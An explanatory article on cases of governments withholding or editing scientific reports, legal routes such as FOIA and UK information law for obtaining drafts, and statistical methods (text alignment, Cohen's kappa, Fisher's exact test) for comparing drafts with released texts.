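Bhattacharya objected that the design includes only people with symptoms and so leaves out vaccinated people who never became ill. Leaving them out is not a flaw in itself, because their absence lowers the number of vaccinated people among the cases. In the hospital data, 12% of the controls but only 6% of the cases had received the vaccine.

He argued more convincingly that earlier infections and differences in behaviour could skew the results, an objection described in ABC News' *COVID-19 vaccine study that was blocked from CDC journal is published elsewhere* (2026). He wrote that the estimate could be too high or too low, and that "it's impossible to tell" which.

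That is too strong with respect to earlier infections. KFF's *Estimating Effectiveness of Influenza and COVID-19 Vaccines*, a guide to the design from a health policy organisation, notes that studies which ignore infection history can underestimate how well Covid-19 vaccines work. Wiegand and colleagues ignored it and acknowledged that a rise in infections just before the vaccines became available might have lowered their estimate. They also listed behaviour and antiviral treatment as possible remaining sources of error, but did not say whether these would raise or lower the estimate.

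Supporters of the design argued that earlier infection shouldn't matter much when so many Americans have already had the virus. They also pointed out that health officials had not proposed another realistic way to produce timely estimates. A randomised trial would avoid most of these problems, but researchers generally consider it unethical to give people a placebo in place of an approved vaccine.

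At a CDC forum in June, Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician at the health department, asked why researchers had not used longer-term studies of Covid-19 vaccines. *Evaluating COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness across epidemiologic designs* has some evidence on the difference that might make. It compared a test-negative study with a cohort study, which tracks infections in vaccinated and unvaccinated people over time, using the population of Qatar in 2021. The Pfizer vaccine's estimated effectiveness against severe disease was 96.3% in the test-negative study and 98.0% in the cohort study. Against any infection, it was 71.0% and 78.0%.

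The test-negative estimates were lower, so in this comparison the method did not overstate the vaccine's effectiveness. But the data come from 2021, when far fewer people had been infected, and two observational studies of the same population can share a bias.

Bhattacharya's concerns would have justified a prominent caveat, but they were a weak reason to reject a paper that already listed such limitations. They also applied to the flu study. The health department answered that he had not been in a position to review that paper and would have raised the same concerns if he had. This may well be true, since he had just become acting director. But it doesn't explain why he applied a general doubt about a standard method to a finished paper instead of to the design of future ones.

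### Publication in an outside journal

The study came out in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open* on 23 June 2026, 96 days after the CDC's original date. The manuscript had already leaked, and Inside Medicine's *Here's the Covid-19 vaccine paper the CDC censored* published it in April. It put the vaccine's effectiveness against hospitalisation at 53% to 55%. The journal article gives 55% for all adults in the study and 53% for those aged 65 or over, so the main hospital estimates did not change during outside peer review.

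Bhattacharya had defended his decision partly by noting that the CDC's journal does not use peer review. Sonja Rasmussen, a former editor-in-chief, told Inside Medicine that the journal uses internal review because it is faster and because the journal must be consistent with CDC recommendations, since readers consider it the "voice of CDC". That need for consistency gives a director some claim to a say in the journal's contents, but it also makes the journal a poor place for findings that the agency's leaders might not welcome.

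Michelle Barron, one of the study's authors, believes the CDC withheld the paper because it did not fit the agenda of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of the vaccines. "Science was never the issue," she said in The Spokesman-Review's *CDC’s chief blocked a covid vaccine study*. A department spokeswoman, Emily Hilliard, did not address the allegation directly but said the CDC does not base scientific determinations on "predetermined conclusions". The CDC's chief science officer, Althea Grant-Lenzy, said Bhattacharya's decision meant that the authors had to address his concerns, not that the paper would never appear, and that they were free to take it to an outside journal.

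No document showing a political motive has come to light. Another journal accepted the study, which makes it harder to argue that it was unfit to publish, but peer reviewers can accept a paper whose estimates later turn out to be wrong. Outsiders can establish only that the director intervened after the agency's own scientists had cleared the paper, and that the public got the official figures three months late.

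### The cancelled nature assessment

The Trump administration disbanded the National Nature Assessment in January 2025, when its authors were weeks from submitting their first full draft. President Biden had ordered the assessment, the first comprehensive account of the condition of nature in the United States, on Earth Day in 2022.

Einhorn describes in *Nature Report, Killed by Trump, Is Released Independently* how the project's director, Phillip Levin, left the government and continued the work with about 125 researchers who were not federal employees. Nearly all the authors were already unpaid volunteers, but the group still had to raise more than $3 million, mostly from foundations, for administrative staff, technical support and scientific review. In March 2026 it released an 868-page draft under a new name, the Nature Record. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine,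 which would have reviewed the government's version, agreed to review this one.

The draft estimates that 34% of plant species and 40% of animal species are at risk of extinction. It describes the country's freshwater ecosystems as in crisis but also has a chapter on "bright spots" where nature is doing better.

The Nature Record builds on the cancelled work and has most of the same authors, but they had another year to write it and no longer worked for the government, so its estimates should not be described as suppressed government findings. Without the unfinished federal draft, nobody can tell which sentences would have appeared in an official report or what reviewers would have changed. The federal assessment also synthesized existing research, so its individual findings were already available to anyone who knew where to look. The main loss was an official consensus that policymakers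 would have found hard to ignore.

The reason for the cancellation is also unclear. Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, did not directly answer questions about the assessment, but referred to the administration's efforts to cut waste and "ideological pet projects". Equity and environmental justice, which Biden valued and Trump derided, are themes throughout the draft. A new government may reasonably stop funding its predecessor's projects, and cancelling an unfinished project is weaker evidence of suppression than withholding a finished report.

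The administration had less freedom with the national climate assessments, which Congress requires and the government has published since 2000. It dismissed the people writing the next one, and the Department of Energy released a separate report that played down the threat of climate change. In January 2026 a judge ruled that the government had broken the law in how it commissioned that report. It is easier to challenge the absence of a report that the law requires than the end of a project based on a president's order, but a substitute report can make the absence less obvious.

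The independent draft had 13 chapters but lacked the two that would summarise them, because the authors wanted comments on the evidence first. They planned to publish the final version in late autumn 2026.

### A redacted report and a shortened one in Britain

Britain's environment department, Defra, drafted a paper called *Shale Gas Rural Economy Impacts* in 2014, when the government was promoting fracking. That August it released the paper with 63 passages removed. The Information Commissioner, who enforces rights of access to official information, ordered Defra to publish the full text, which it did in July 2015.

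The full text cited evidence that houses within a mile of a well could lose up to 7% of their value, and that owners somewhat further away might have to pay more for insurance. Defra replied that the paper was an incomplete internal draft with no new evidence or peer review. Those are fair reasons not to treat the 7% as an official forecast, but the department could have stated them on the first page in 2014 and left the passages in. Lancashire's councillors were considering applications to frack while the full text was secret, and they rejected one in the week of its release.

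In January 2026 the British government published *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and national security*, a shortened version of an assessment. Unlike a redacted report, a shortened one may have no visible gaps, so a reader who has only that version can't tell where material is missing or how much.

The published version warns that the collapse of ecosystems abroad threatens Britain's security and prosperity, but officials may still have removed something bleaker. They may also have had good reasons to cut, because a security assessment can draw on secret intelligence or contain judgments about other countries that would cause diplomatic trouble. Disclosing that passages had been redacted would help readers judge whether the cuts were justified, without revealing any secrets.

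### A study of many incidents

In *From anecdote to evidence*, Thorneloe and three colleagues (2026) looked for patterns across many such incidents. They work for the firm Research Consulting and carried out the study with #DefendResearch, which opposes censorship of research. They collected 244 scholarly and news sources on the US government's treatment of public health research since January 2025. From these they took more than 4,200 extracts describing individual incidents and labelled each one so that similar extracts could be grouped.

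The study divides the threats into three levels: the research record, the institutions that fund and carry out research, and individual researchers. Withholding can happen at any level. At the individual level, for example, the Department of Veterans Affairs ordered its scientists not to publish or speak publicly without clearance from political appointees.

*Documenting the Trump administration assault on public health research* (Salmon, 2026) reports the removal of vaccine information statements from the CDC's website and changes to research datasets, in many cases without explanation. An unexplained change to a dataset may be worse than a missing report, because researchers can keep using the data without knowing it has changed.

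Agencies also dropped questions on gender identity and sexual orientation from roughly 360 federal data collections and ended surveys on subjects such as maternal health and food security. In these cases, agencies did not withhold existing findings but stopped collecting the data needed to produce new ones.

Restoration was often incomplete. Only about a third of the reversals the study tracked were straightforward restorations, according to its summary (Research Consulting, 2026). Some federal health data tools went back online with notices that the agency intended to remove them again. The summary also notes that Kennedy had considered barring government scientists from publishing in several leading medical journals, including *JAMA*. A broad ban could have closed the route by which the vaccine study reached the public.

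The study gives good evidence that these practices exist and of how they work. Its sample can't show how common they are, because it leaves out reports that were released intact. The 4,200 extracts average about 17 per source, and several can describe the same incident. News outlets also repeat one another, and counting such articles as independent confirmations would overstate the evidence. For example, CIDRAP News and IBTimes UK both drew on the Washington Post's reporting about the vaccine study.

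The sources also over-represent incidents that leave a public trail. The study describes challenges to cuts in research funding as the best-documented response to the government's actions, and refusal to comply as the least documented. That may be because refusal was rare, or because a scientist who quietly refuses an order seldom makes the news. Self-censorship leaves even less trace, and a scientist who drops a sentence before showing anyone the draft will probably not appear in any of the 244 sources.

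Comparing this administration with earlier ones would require the same kind of search for each. The report's purpose was to document censorship, which may have affected what was searched for and how the findings were labelled. Five peer reviewers critiqued the work, and four of them read the full report before publication. One of the four was Jules Barbati-Dajches, the Union of Concerned Scientists analyst who had already criticised the administration's order on "gold standard science".

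Other tallies differ in what they count. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2026) defines an "attack on science" as an action, statement or decision by an elected official or political appointee that results in censored, manipulated, forged or misleading science. This definition excludes a report withheld by a career manager on his own initiative. The Democratic minority on the Senate subcommittee counted 57 instances in eight months in which the administration had "undermined science", a broader phrase that covers a suppressed measles forecast and the deletion of data from websites. The totals therefore can't be added together, and a rise from one tally to the next might only reflect a wider definition.

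## Obtaining drafts and establishing what they are

Outsiders learned how officials had edited the fracking study and the climate reports because somebody obtained the drafts. Anyone looking for a draft should try the cheap and legally safe sources first. The estimates in the table are rough.

| Source | Cost | Delay | What is often missing | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published review drafts and comment files | None | None | Edits made after the comment period | None |
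| Web archives | None | None | Anything the agency never posted | Very low |
| Information requests | Usually little or nothing | Weeks to years | Passages the agency blacks out | None for the requester |
| Inquiries by legislators or inspectors general | None, but an investigator has to take an interest | One to several years | Whatever the investigators don't publish | Low for readers, higher for witnesses |
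| Litigation | Lawyers' fees, which a winning requester may recover | Years | Whatever the court lets the agency keep | Losing the case |
| Authors and whistleblowers | None | Days or weeks | Other versions and the surrounding e-mails | Serious for the source, sometimes for the recipient |

### Drafts that are already public

Agencies often post a draft for comment, and some later publish the comments with the authors' replies. A comment file can show both that a sentence changed and why. An editor of the *Climate Science Special Report*, a 2017 US government assessment, told the environmental news site Grist that the authors had kept "a detailed, point by point reply to hundreds of comments".

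Officials may make further edits after the comment period, and the reasons for those won't be in the comment file. If a finding is in the review draft but not in the released version, and no commenter asked for its removal, it is worth asking the agency why it was cut.

If the agency has taken a draft down, a web archive may still have a copy. The archived page's address usually contains the date and time of capture, which is good evidence that the text was public by then, though not of when it was written. A quick search for a distinctive sentence from the draft, in quotation marks, may turn up copies on other sites.

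### The climate draft that wasn't a leak

In December 2016 the government released a draft of the *Climate Science Special Report* for public comment. The following August, the New York Times reported that it had obtained the same draft, which it described as not yet public, and that scientists feared the Trump administration would suppress it. Bob Kopp, one of the report's lead authors, pointed out the earlier release on Twitter in posts that The Daily Signal reproduced.

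The Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, had held a copy of the draft since January. The draft was also on a National Academies website, according to Salon (2017). The Times corrected its story on 9 August, but only at the foot of the article. The Washington Post (2017) argued that such a large error called for a correction at the top.

Within hours of its first story, the Times had also published a later draft that really was unreleased. Grist compared the two drafts and found little sign of suppression. Of the earlier draft's 65 key messages, 33 had become stronger, 28 had barely changed, one was softer and three were gone. The later draft added six new ones. Grist found no evidence that any official had ordered a politically motivated change.

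The mistake gave the report's critics an easy reply. Lamar Smith, chairman of the House Science Committee, dismissed the "so-called leaked climate assessment" because it had been "public for months" and federal agencies were reviewing it. He seems to have confused two drafts himself, since the agencies were presumably reviewing the later one. Some of the report's authors told Grist that the publicity had made interference more likely.

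### Asking a US agency

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a US federal agency for a document, and the agency has 20 working days to respond. The Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026) gives total fees of $2.5 million for 1.6 million processed requests, or about $1.50 each.

The main drawback is delay. The backlog of overdue requests grew by 27% in fiscal 2025, to 339,671. At the large agencies, the number of full-time staff handling requests fell by 16%, according to OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). An administrative appeal against a refusal took another 94 days on average.

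These totals are a poor guide to a request to NIST, because 60% of all requests went to the Department of Homeland Security. Reason's *The Freedom of Information Act Is Failing Due to Government Bloat* (2025) gives an average wait of 836 days at the Department of Commerce, NIST's parent, in fiscal 2024, apparently for complex requests. The department took an average of 20 to 30 days for simple requests in fiscal 2025.

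A requester should, if possible, ask for one identified document rather than "all drafts and correspondence". In a British case published by The National Archives, someone asked Greenwich council for the draft attached to an e-mail sent at 12:21 on 21 February 2022. The council refused to release the draft but confirmed that it had it, which is useful to know.

### The US exemption for drafts

An agency that refuses to release a draft will most likely cite FOIA's exemption 5, which covers internal memoranda and letters that the agency could normally keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. For drafts, the relevant part is the "deliberative process privilege", which applies only to documents that are both *predecisional* (written before the agency settled its position) and *deliberative* (part of the discussion that led there). The privilege doesn't apply to records that are at least 25 years old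 on the day of the request, a limit that the White House's 2002 climate edits won't reach until 2027.

Courts do not consider why a requester wants the document, according to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption. A journalist with good evidence of censorship therefore has no stronger claim than anyone else.

The exemption generally doesn't cover facts, and in the filter example the 40% figure for hot water is a fact. But the choice of facts can count as deliberation. In 2006 a court let the Department of the Interior withhold factual information it had considered but left out of a final report, because releasing it "would reveal the editorial judgment" of its staff. By that reasoning, an agency could withhold the 40% figure because someone had cut it.

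Other courts have been less willing to let agencies withhold factual summaries. A federal appeals court held in 2007 that facts don't become privileged merely because they summarise a larger body of information. Requesters can sue where they live, where the records are or in Washington, so the choice of court may matter.

A separate request for the data can also be useful, because courts have ordered the release of raw research data and of a computer model that worked like "a specialized calculator", but have protected successive drafts of a model whose design involved scientists' judgment. Someone with the temperature and lead readings from the filter test could work out the 40% without seeing any draft.

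Edits to a press release may be as hard to obtain as edits to a report, because some courts have applied the privilege to discussions of how to present an existing policy to the press.

### The foreseeable-harm test

Since 2016 an agency has also had to show that it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. Attorney General Janet Reno had adopted a similar test as government policy in 1993, as the Department of Justice explained at the time. The department's *Exemption 5* (2023), a set of training slides, lists drafts as a standard example of deliberative documents but adds that they "can be good candidates for release".

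In the leading case, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press sought records including drafts of an inspector general's report on FBI agents who had impersonated journalists. The Department of Justice's *Reporters Comm. for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2021) summarises the appeals court's ruling. The court held that the drafts were privileged, even where the final report had used their wording, but it rejected the government's "cookie-cutter" claims of harm. An agency must explain why releasing the particular material would, not just could, impair its deliberations.

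The court also ruled that the FBI's comments on the draft's factual accuracy were not deliberative. The FBI wrote them on a form with room only for the location of an error, the fact in question and the correction. An outsider might therefore obtain a list of factual corrections even when the draft stays secret.

The government then filed a more detailed explanation, arguing that releasing the draft would discourage frank discussion between the inspector general and the FBI and confuse the public about the final findings. A lower court accepted this explanation, according to the Department of Justice's *The Reps. Comm. for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2022), and the draft stayed secret. The test makes it riskier for an agency to withhold a draft without a careful explanation, but an agency that gives one can often still meet the test.

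### Finished drafts that managers shelve

The Supreme Court's decision in *United States Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club, Inc.* (2021) matters for reports that managers never approve. In December 2013, staff at two wildlife agencies completed draft opinions on an EPA rule on industrial plants' intake of cooling water. They concluded that the rule was likely to jeopardise protected species. Their superiors neither approved the drafts nor sent them to the EPA. The EPA later revised the rule, and in 2014 the agencies found no jeopardy in a joint opinion.

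The Sierra Club, an environmental group, argued that the drafts were the agencies' final opinion on the 2013 version of the rule. The court disagreed by seven votes to two. It held that a document is final if the agency treats it as its settled view, not simply because nothing follows it. The label "draft" isn't decisive, but it was accurate here because the agencies could still have changed their minds.

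The decision makes sense for a proposal that was discussed further and changed. It is more troubling for a completed scientific evaluation, because a manager who dislikes the result can help keep the text secret by never approving it.

### Information requests in Britain

British law gives requesters more grounds to argue for disclosure. Section 35 of the UK Freedom of Information Act, *Formulation of government policy, etc*, covers information about the making of government policy, and section 36 covers information whose release would harm the conduct of public affairs. Under either section, officials must normally release the information unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in releasing it. A requester who can show that a summary probably left out a finding can cite that as a reason for disclosure.

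Section 35 stops protecting statistics that informed a policy once the government has made its decision. Other exemptions may still apply, including one for continuing research programmes. ICO's *The public interest test* notes a Supreme Court ruling of July 2025 that officials may add together the public interest in withholding information under several exemptions. This will probably help departments that have several moderate reasons to refuse but no strong one.

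The right to environmental information is stronger. It derives from a 1998 international convention, as the Upper Tribunal (2019) explained, and includes a presumption in favour of disclosure. Officials can refuse to release "unfinished documents", which include drafts even after the final version is published, but they must still weigh the public interest.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) sets out how it judges the usual objections in ICO's *Regulation 12(4)(d)* (2023):

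- *Officials need a safe space to think.* This carries weight while they are still writing. In a case about drafts of a report on wind-farm noise, the commissioner found that the need had gone, because the final version had been out for 14 months.
- *Disclosure would make future authors less frank.* The ICO treats this with caution, because officials are supposed to give robust advice anyway.
- *The draft would mislead people.* Officials can usually publish an explanation with it. The commissioner accepted the objection for a draft on incinerator ash because the Environment Agency did not have the corrected data.

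The outcomes of requests still vary. The Information Commissioner ordered the release of a draft report in *Bridge Parish Council (Local Government)* (2022) but upheld a refusal to release documents about Shell's Brent oil field in *Department for Energy Security & Net Zero* (2023). The right to environmental information covered the British shale gas report, but it probably wouldn't cover most tests of AI models.

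### Do drafts deserve this protection?

The US privilege is meant to encourage frank discussion, prevent the early disclosure of policies and avoid confusing the public with reasons that the agency did not adopt. Once the final text is out, early disclosure is no longer a concern and a covering note can deal with most confusion, so the case for secrecy rests mainly on encouraging frank discussion.

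Scientists need to be able to write a bad first draft or tell a colleague that an analysis is wrong. A US court worried that exposing their "nascent thoughts" would discourage them from taking intellectual risks. Fear of disclosure can also lead people to avoid putting discussions in writing, as when Cooney asked a colleague not to discuss the EPA's climate section by e-mail.

However, the privilege that protects scientists trying out ideas also protects officials who cut unwelcome results. A British tribunal found it "implausible" that an outside adviser with a reputation to protect would work less thoroughly because a draft might become public. The Campaign for Freedom of Information, a British pressure group, argues that existing law protects internal discussion more than adequately.

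A reasonable compromise would be to keep the scientists' early drafts private but publish the draft as it stands after scientific review. Readers could then see what changed during clearance, when the motive for a cut is most open to question.

### Inquiries, lawsuits and insiders

FOIA's exemptions don't apply to Congress, so a committee can often get drafts that an agency would refuse to give a journalist. An outsider can't start a congressional inquiry but can send evidence to a committee or an inspector general. Results often come slowly, and a committee may print only the passages that support its case, so it's worth checking whether it has also published the full documents.

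A requester can sue once an agency misses its deadline. The agency normally has to give the court a list of the documents it is withholding, with its reasons, so even an unsuccessful lawsuit may reveal how many drafts exist and when staff wrote them. The FBI case began in 2015, and the draft was still secret in 2022. Requesters sometimes win, as in *Citizens for Responsibility & Ethics in Wash. v. U.S. Dep't of State* (vLex), where the State Department could not justify its redactions to an internal report. The US framework for AI testing has already led to a lawsuit.

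Authors can be the fastest source, and asking one to explain a public draft carries little risk. Asking for an unreleased draft is riskier because the author could lose their job for sharing it or, if it contains classified material or trade secrets, be prosecuted. US law protects federal employees who disclose some kinds of scientific censorship, but the conditions are narrow, so a potential source should see a lawyer before sharing a draft.

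### Checking what a draft is

Readers can misinterpret a genuine draft if they are wrong about its date or stage of review. Title pages help establish both, but version numbers may not. In one case before the Upper Tribunal, someone had asked a British department for drafts 1, 35 and 68 and three "official" drafts of the same document. Draft 35 might come before or after scientific review, and only the covering e-mail or the clearance log would show which.

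File metadata, the hidden information that software stores with a document, can also mislead. The date in a file usually shows when somebody saved it, not when it was released. For example, the Supreme Court's website has a file comparing two versions of its opinion in the Sierra Club case. The versions differ only in punctuation and spacing. The older one carries the date 2 March 2021, but the court announced its decision on 4 March.

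The "author" in a draft's metadata may be whoever created the template, and the name on a tracked change comes from the computer's settings. An assistant may have typed in a superior's edits, or a superior may have pasted in a scientist's. Accepting the changes or converting the file to PDF can remove the record of edits. Requesters should therefore ask for the original word-processor file, which US agencies must provide if they can readily do so.

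The best check is to ask someone who worked on the text. Kopp quickly recognised the 2017 climate draft, and three people who knew the fracking study confirmed the EPA drafts. A second copy from an independent source also makes forgery less likely.

### A record for each version

An inquirer who obtains a draft should fill in a short record that day and keep an untouched copy of the file. One example is the draft that the New York Times mistook for a leak.

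| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Title and version | *Climate Science Special Report*, public review draft |
| Date of the text, and the evidence for it | December 2016, according to Kopp |
| Stage of review | Public comment; before the agencies' final review |
| Authors and known editors | Scientists including Kopp and Katharine Hayhoe; no known political edits |
| Source, and date obtained | Internet Archive; add the date of download |
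| Earliest public copy | Released for comment in December 2016; on the Internet Archive from January 2017 |
| File details | Format, size, metadata, and a hash (a code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters it) |
| Tracked changes and comments | None, some or removed; note whose names appear |
| Missing or blacked-out parts | List the pages and any reasons given |
| Who confirmed it | Kopp, a lead author |
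| Still unknown | Which edits came after the comment period, and who asked for them |

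## Comparing a draft with the released text

A reader can compare a draft with the released text to establish which findings were removed, which were weakened, and whether these changes mostly favor one conclusion. The comparison takes seven steps.

1. Align the two texts, so that each passage in the draft sits next to its counterpart in the release.
2. Run a word-level comparison to find every change.
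3. List the findings in the draft and mark those that the publisher would rather not announce.
4. Code each finding as kept, softened, strengthened or omitted.
5. Measure how far two coders agree.
6. Test whether the losses fell mainly on the unwelcome findings.
7. Look for evidence of why the text changed.

Software can do most of the first two steps, but the rest take human judgment. If several drafts exist, it is best to compare each one with the next. Comparing successive drafts of the EPA's fracking summary, for instance, showed to within 18 days when the phrase "widespread, systemic" was added.

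### Aligning the texts

The reader has to know which passages correspond before comparing their words. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of research on how texts change, describes the usual routine. A program first splits each text into units, usually sentences. Paragraphs are often too large, because an editor may have fixed the grammar of one sentence and deleted the finding in the next.

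The program then pairs each unit with its counterpart, ideally by matching paragraphs first and then the sentences within them. Simple programs pair sentences that share words. Others use a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, which works better when an editor has rewritten the sentence.

Mistakes at this stage affect every later step, so a person should check every sentence that the program doesn't match. Searching the release for a distinctive number from the draft is often enough.

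### What a word-level comparison finds and misses

Most comparison programs look for the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. They mark the remaining words as deletions or insertions.

Suppose the draft of the invented filter report reads "The filter removed only 40% of the lead from hot water" and the release reads "The filter removed less of the lead from hot water". The longest common subsequence is "The filter removed of the lead from hot water", which has nine words. The draft has 11 words and the release has 10, so there are 11 + 10 − 2 × 9 = 3 changes: two deletions ("only" and "40%") and one insertion ("less").

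To find the subsequence, the program fills in a table. Let L(i, j) be its length for the first i words of the draft and the first j words of the release, with L equal to zero if i or j is zero. Then

L(i, j) = L(i − 1, j − 1) + 1 if word i of the draft matches word j of the release

L(i, j) = the larger of L(i − 1, j) and L(i, j − 1) if it does not

The last entry in the table is the length for the two whole texts, and tracing back from it recovers the words.

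This method always finds a deleted number, but it reports moved text as deleted and inserted. If an editor changes "In hot water the filter removed 40% of the lead" to "The filter removed 40% of the lead in hot water", the meaning stays the same, but the program reports three deletions and three insertions. A whole section that has been moved looks as if someone deleted it and wrote a new one.

Hermansson and Cross (2016) point out in *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts* that cutting and pasting is common in political drafting, so standard programs exaggerate how much a text has changed. Their program, DocuToads, identifies moved passages as moves.

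Rewording is harder to handle because the number of changed words is a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. "The filter left 60% of the lead in hot water" gives the same result as the draft, but a word-level comparison shows several changes, including the loss of the 40% figure. An editor can also reverse a finding by inserting the single word "not".

Hermansson and Cross defend word counts for legislation, where every word may have legal force and drafters follow strict conventions. They see some of the same features in IPCC reports but advise caution with other kinds of text. In a press release, the comparison helps find changes, but a person then has to judge how each one affects the findings.

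### Listing and coding the findings

Someone who hasn't seen the released text should list the draft's important findings, because anyone who has seen it may concentrate on the findings they know to be missing. The list should also record where each finding appeared in the draft, since an editor can soften a result by moving it from the first page to a footnote.

Another person should mark the adverse findings, meaning those the publishing agency would rather not announce. This person needs a written definition of "adverse" and shouldn't see the release either, or they may call a finding adverse because the editors cut it. For example, if a ministry has promised the filters to schools, poor results in hot water are adverse.

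The coders then compare the list with the release. The table shows how they might code different versions of the finding that the filter removed 40% of the lead from hot water.

| Code | When it applies | Wording in the release |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The size, conditions, certainty and prominence are the same | "In hot water, the filter took out 40% of the lead." |
| Softened | At least one of them is weaker | "The filter removed less lead from hot water." |
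| Strengthened | At least one of them is stronger | "The filter does not work in hot water." |
| Omitted | The finding appears nowhere in the release | None |

Coders who expect to find censorship may see softening in harmless edits. To guard against this, someone else can label the two passages A and B in random order and ask the coders which makes the stronger statement, if either. This blinding works well for softening but less well for omissions, because a blank space usually shows which text is the release. Coders may also recognise a text that has been in the news.

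Coders should search the whole release before they mark a finding as omitted. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that 32% of the facts in medical consultation notes appeared in more than one place. When they tried to remove a fact completely to create test cases, 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally.

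A draft can also be wrong. The same researchers checked 98 notes written by clinicians against transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. If the underlying report is available, coders should check both the draft and the release against it.

Finally, the coders should check the release for claims that aren't in the draft, since checking only the draft's findings would miss a new headline claim. The categories of spin used in medical research may help them describe a release that keeps a disappointing result but emphasizes something else.

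### How far the coders agree

Suppose the draft of the filter report has 20 findings and two coders mark each one as omitted or kept. Both mark the same 5 as omitted and the same 13 as kept. Of the other two, each coder marks a different one as omitted.

They agree on 18 of 20 findings, or 90%. But two people who mark most findings as kept will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

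κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Each coder marks 30% of the findings as omitted and 70% as kept, so p_e = 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.76. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, so 0.76 is fairly good.

Kappa depends heavily on how common omissions are. If the coders had agreed on 1 omission and 17 kept findings and again split on two, they would still have agreed on 90% of the findings, but kappa would have been only 0.44. It is therefore best to publish the full counts along with kappa. For a scale that includes "softened", a weighted kappa is better because it counts a disagreement between "kept" and "softened" as smaller than one between "kept" and "omitted".

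Written criteria help graders agree. When Fox and colleagues had pairs of language models grade how serious the loss of each fact would be, agreement between the models (kappa) was 0.18 without written criteria and 0.66 with them. The two figures come from different pairs of models and different sets of facts, so the criteria may not account for the whole improvement.

People find it hard to agree on differences in real government texts, too. *SwissGov-RSD* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2025) collected 224 Swiss government web pages in English, German, French and Italian. The versions were supposed to say the same thing, but one German page, for example, had a paragraph on emergency calls that the English version lacked. Trained students marked the differences and rated each from 1 to 5. Where two students marked the same pages, the correlation between their word-by-word ratings was between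 0.44 and 0.65, depending on the language.

The correlation for English and German was only 0.09 at first, and rose to 0.56 when the researchers replaced one student's work. Comparing texts across languages is harder than comparing two English versions, but this shows how much can depend on a single coder, and someone who works alone has no way of noticing the problem.

### Testing for direction

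The retention rate is the share of findings in the reference text that survive in the public summary. Suppose the coders settle their two disagreements by marking one finding as omitted and the other as kept, with this result:

| Findings in the draft | Kept | Omitted | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 adverse | 3 | 5 | 37.5% |
| 12 others | 11 | 1 | 92% |
| All 20 | 14 | 6 | 70% |

The released text omitted most of the adverse findings and almost none of the others, although the overall rate of 70% looks reasonable for a summary. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap this large if an editor had picked the six omitted findings at random.

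There are 38,760 ways to choose 6 findings from 20. Of these, 56 × 12 = 672 include exactly five adverse findings, and another 28 include six. The probability is therefore 700 / 38,760, or p = 0.018. The two-sided test also counts equally unlikely results in the opposite direction, but there are none here, so it gives the same figure.

This p-value is sensitive to how the two disputed findings are coded. Suppose both were adverse. If the coders had marked both as kept, the release would have omitted 4 of the 8 adverse findings, and the two-sided p-value would be 0.11. If they had marked both as omitted, the p-value would be 0.004. With only 20 findings, one or two judgments can decide whether the result looks convincing, so the whole range is worth reporting.

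The test also assumes that the editor decided on each finding separately. If all five adverse findings were in a chapter on hot water and the editor cut the chapter, the editor made only one decision. The probability of cutting all five by chance would then be far higher than 0.018.

Selection is another problem. If editors made random cuts to 50 summaries like this one, about one would show a result this extreme. People also tend to examine a summary because they have heard complaints about it, which makes a striking pattern less surprising.

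A similar test can detect softening. Suppose the editors softened six of the surviving findings and strengthened none. If changes were equally likely to go either way, the chance of six in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.031. But scientific reviewers often ask authors to be more cautious, so an even split is unrealistic. Checking whether editors softened adverse findings more often than others is more informative, but it requires a longer list of findings than this one.

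Neither kappa nor the p-value shows motive. Kappa measures how well two readers agree, and they can agree perfectly that a finding is missing without knowing why. The p-value compares the editor's choices with random ones, but competent editors don't cut at random. If the five adverse findings came from a small test with a doubtful thermometer, an honest scientist might have removed those same five. Repeating the comparison only among findings that the scientists rated as equally certain would partly check for this.

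### How eight climate summaries changed

Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) made a much larger comparison in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*. For each of the eight summaries for policymakers from the IPCC's 2007 and 2013–14 assessment rounds, they compared the draft that governments received for written comments with the version that governments later approved.

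All eight summaries grew, by between 17% and 53%. The researchers also calculated F, the ratio of words deleted to words added. Growth and F together give a rough idea of how much of the draft was deleted. If g is the growth as a share of the draft's length, the deleted share is gF / (1 − F), shown in the last column of the table.

| Summary | Growth in words | F | Deleted share of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
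| 2007, physical science | 25% | 0.07 | 2% |
| 2007, impacts | 17% | 0.47 | 15% |
| 2007, mitigation | 53% | 0.11 | 7% |
| 2007, synthesis | 31% | 0.17 | 6% |
| 2013, physical science | 20% | 0.13 | 3% |
| 2014, impacts | 25% | 0.12 | 3% |
| 2014, mitigation | 27% | 0.33 | 13% |
| 2014, synthesis | 35% | 0.09 | 3% |

Comparing only the total lengths of a draft and the released text can miss large cuts. The 2014 summary on mitigation became 27% longer, but it lost three figures and ten figure panels in the Berlin dispute over country groupings, and its section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233.

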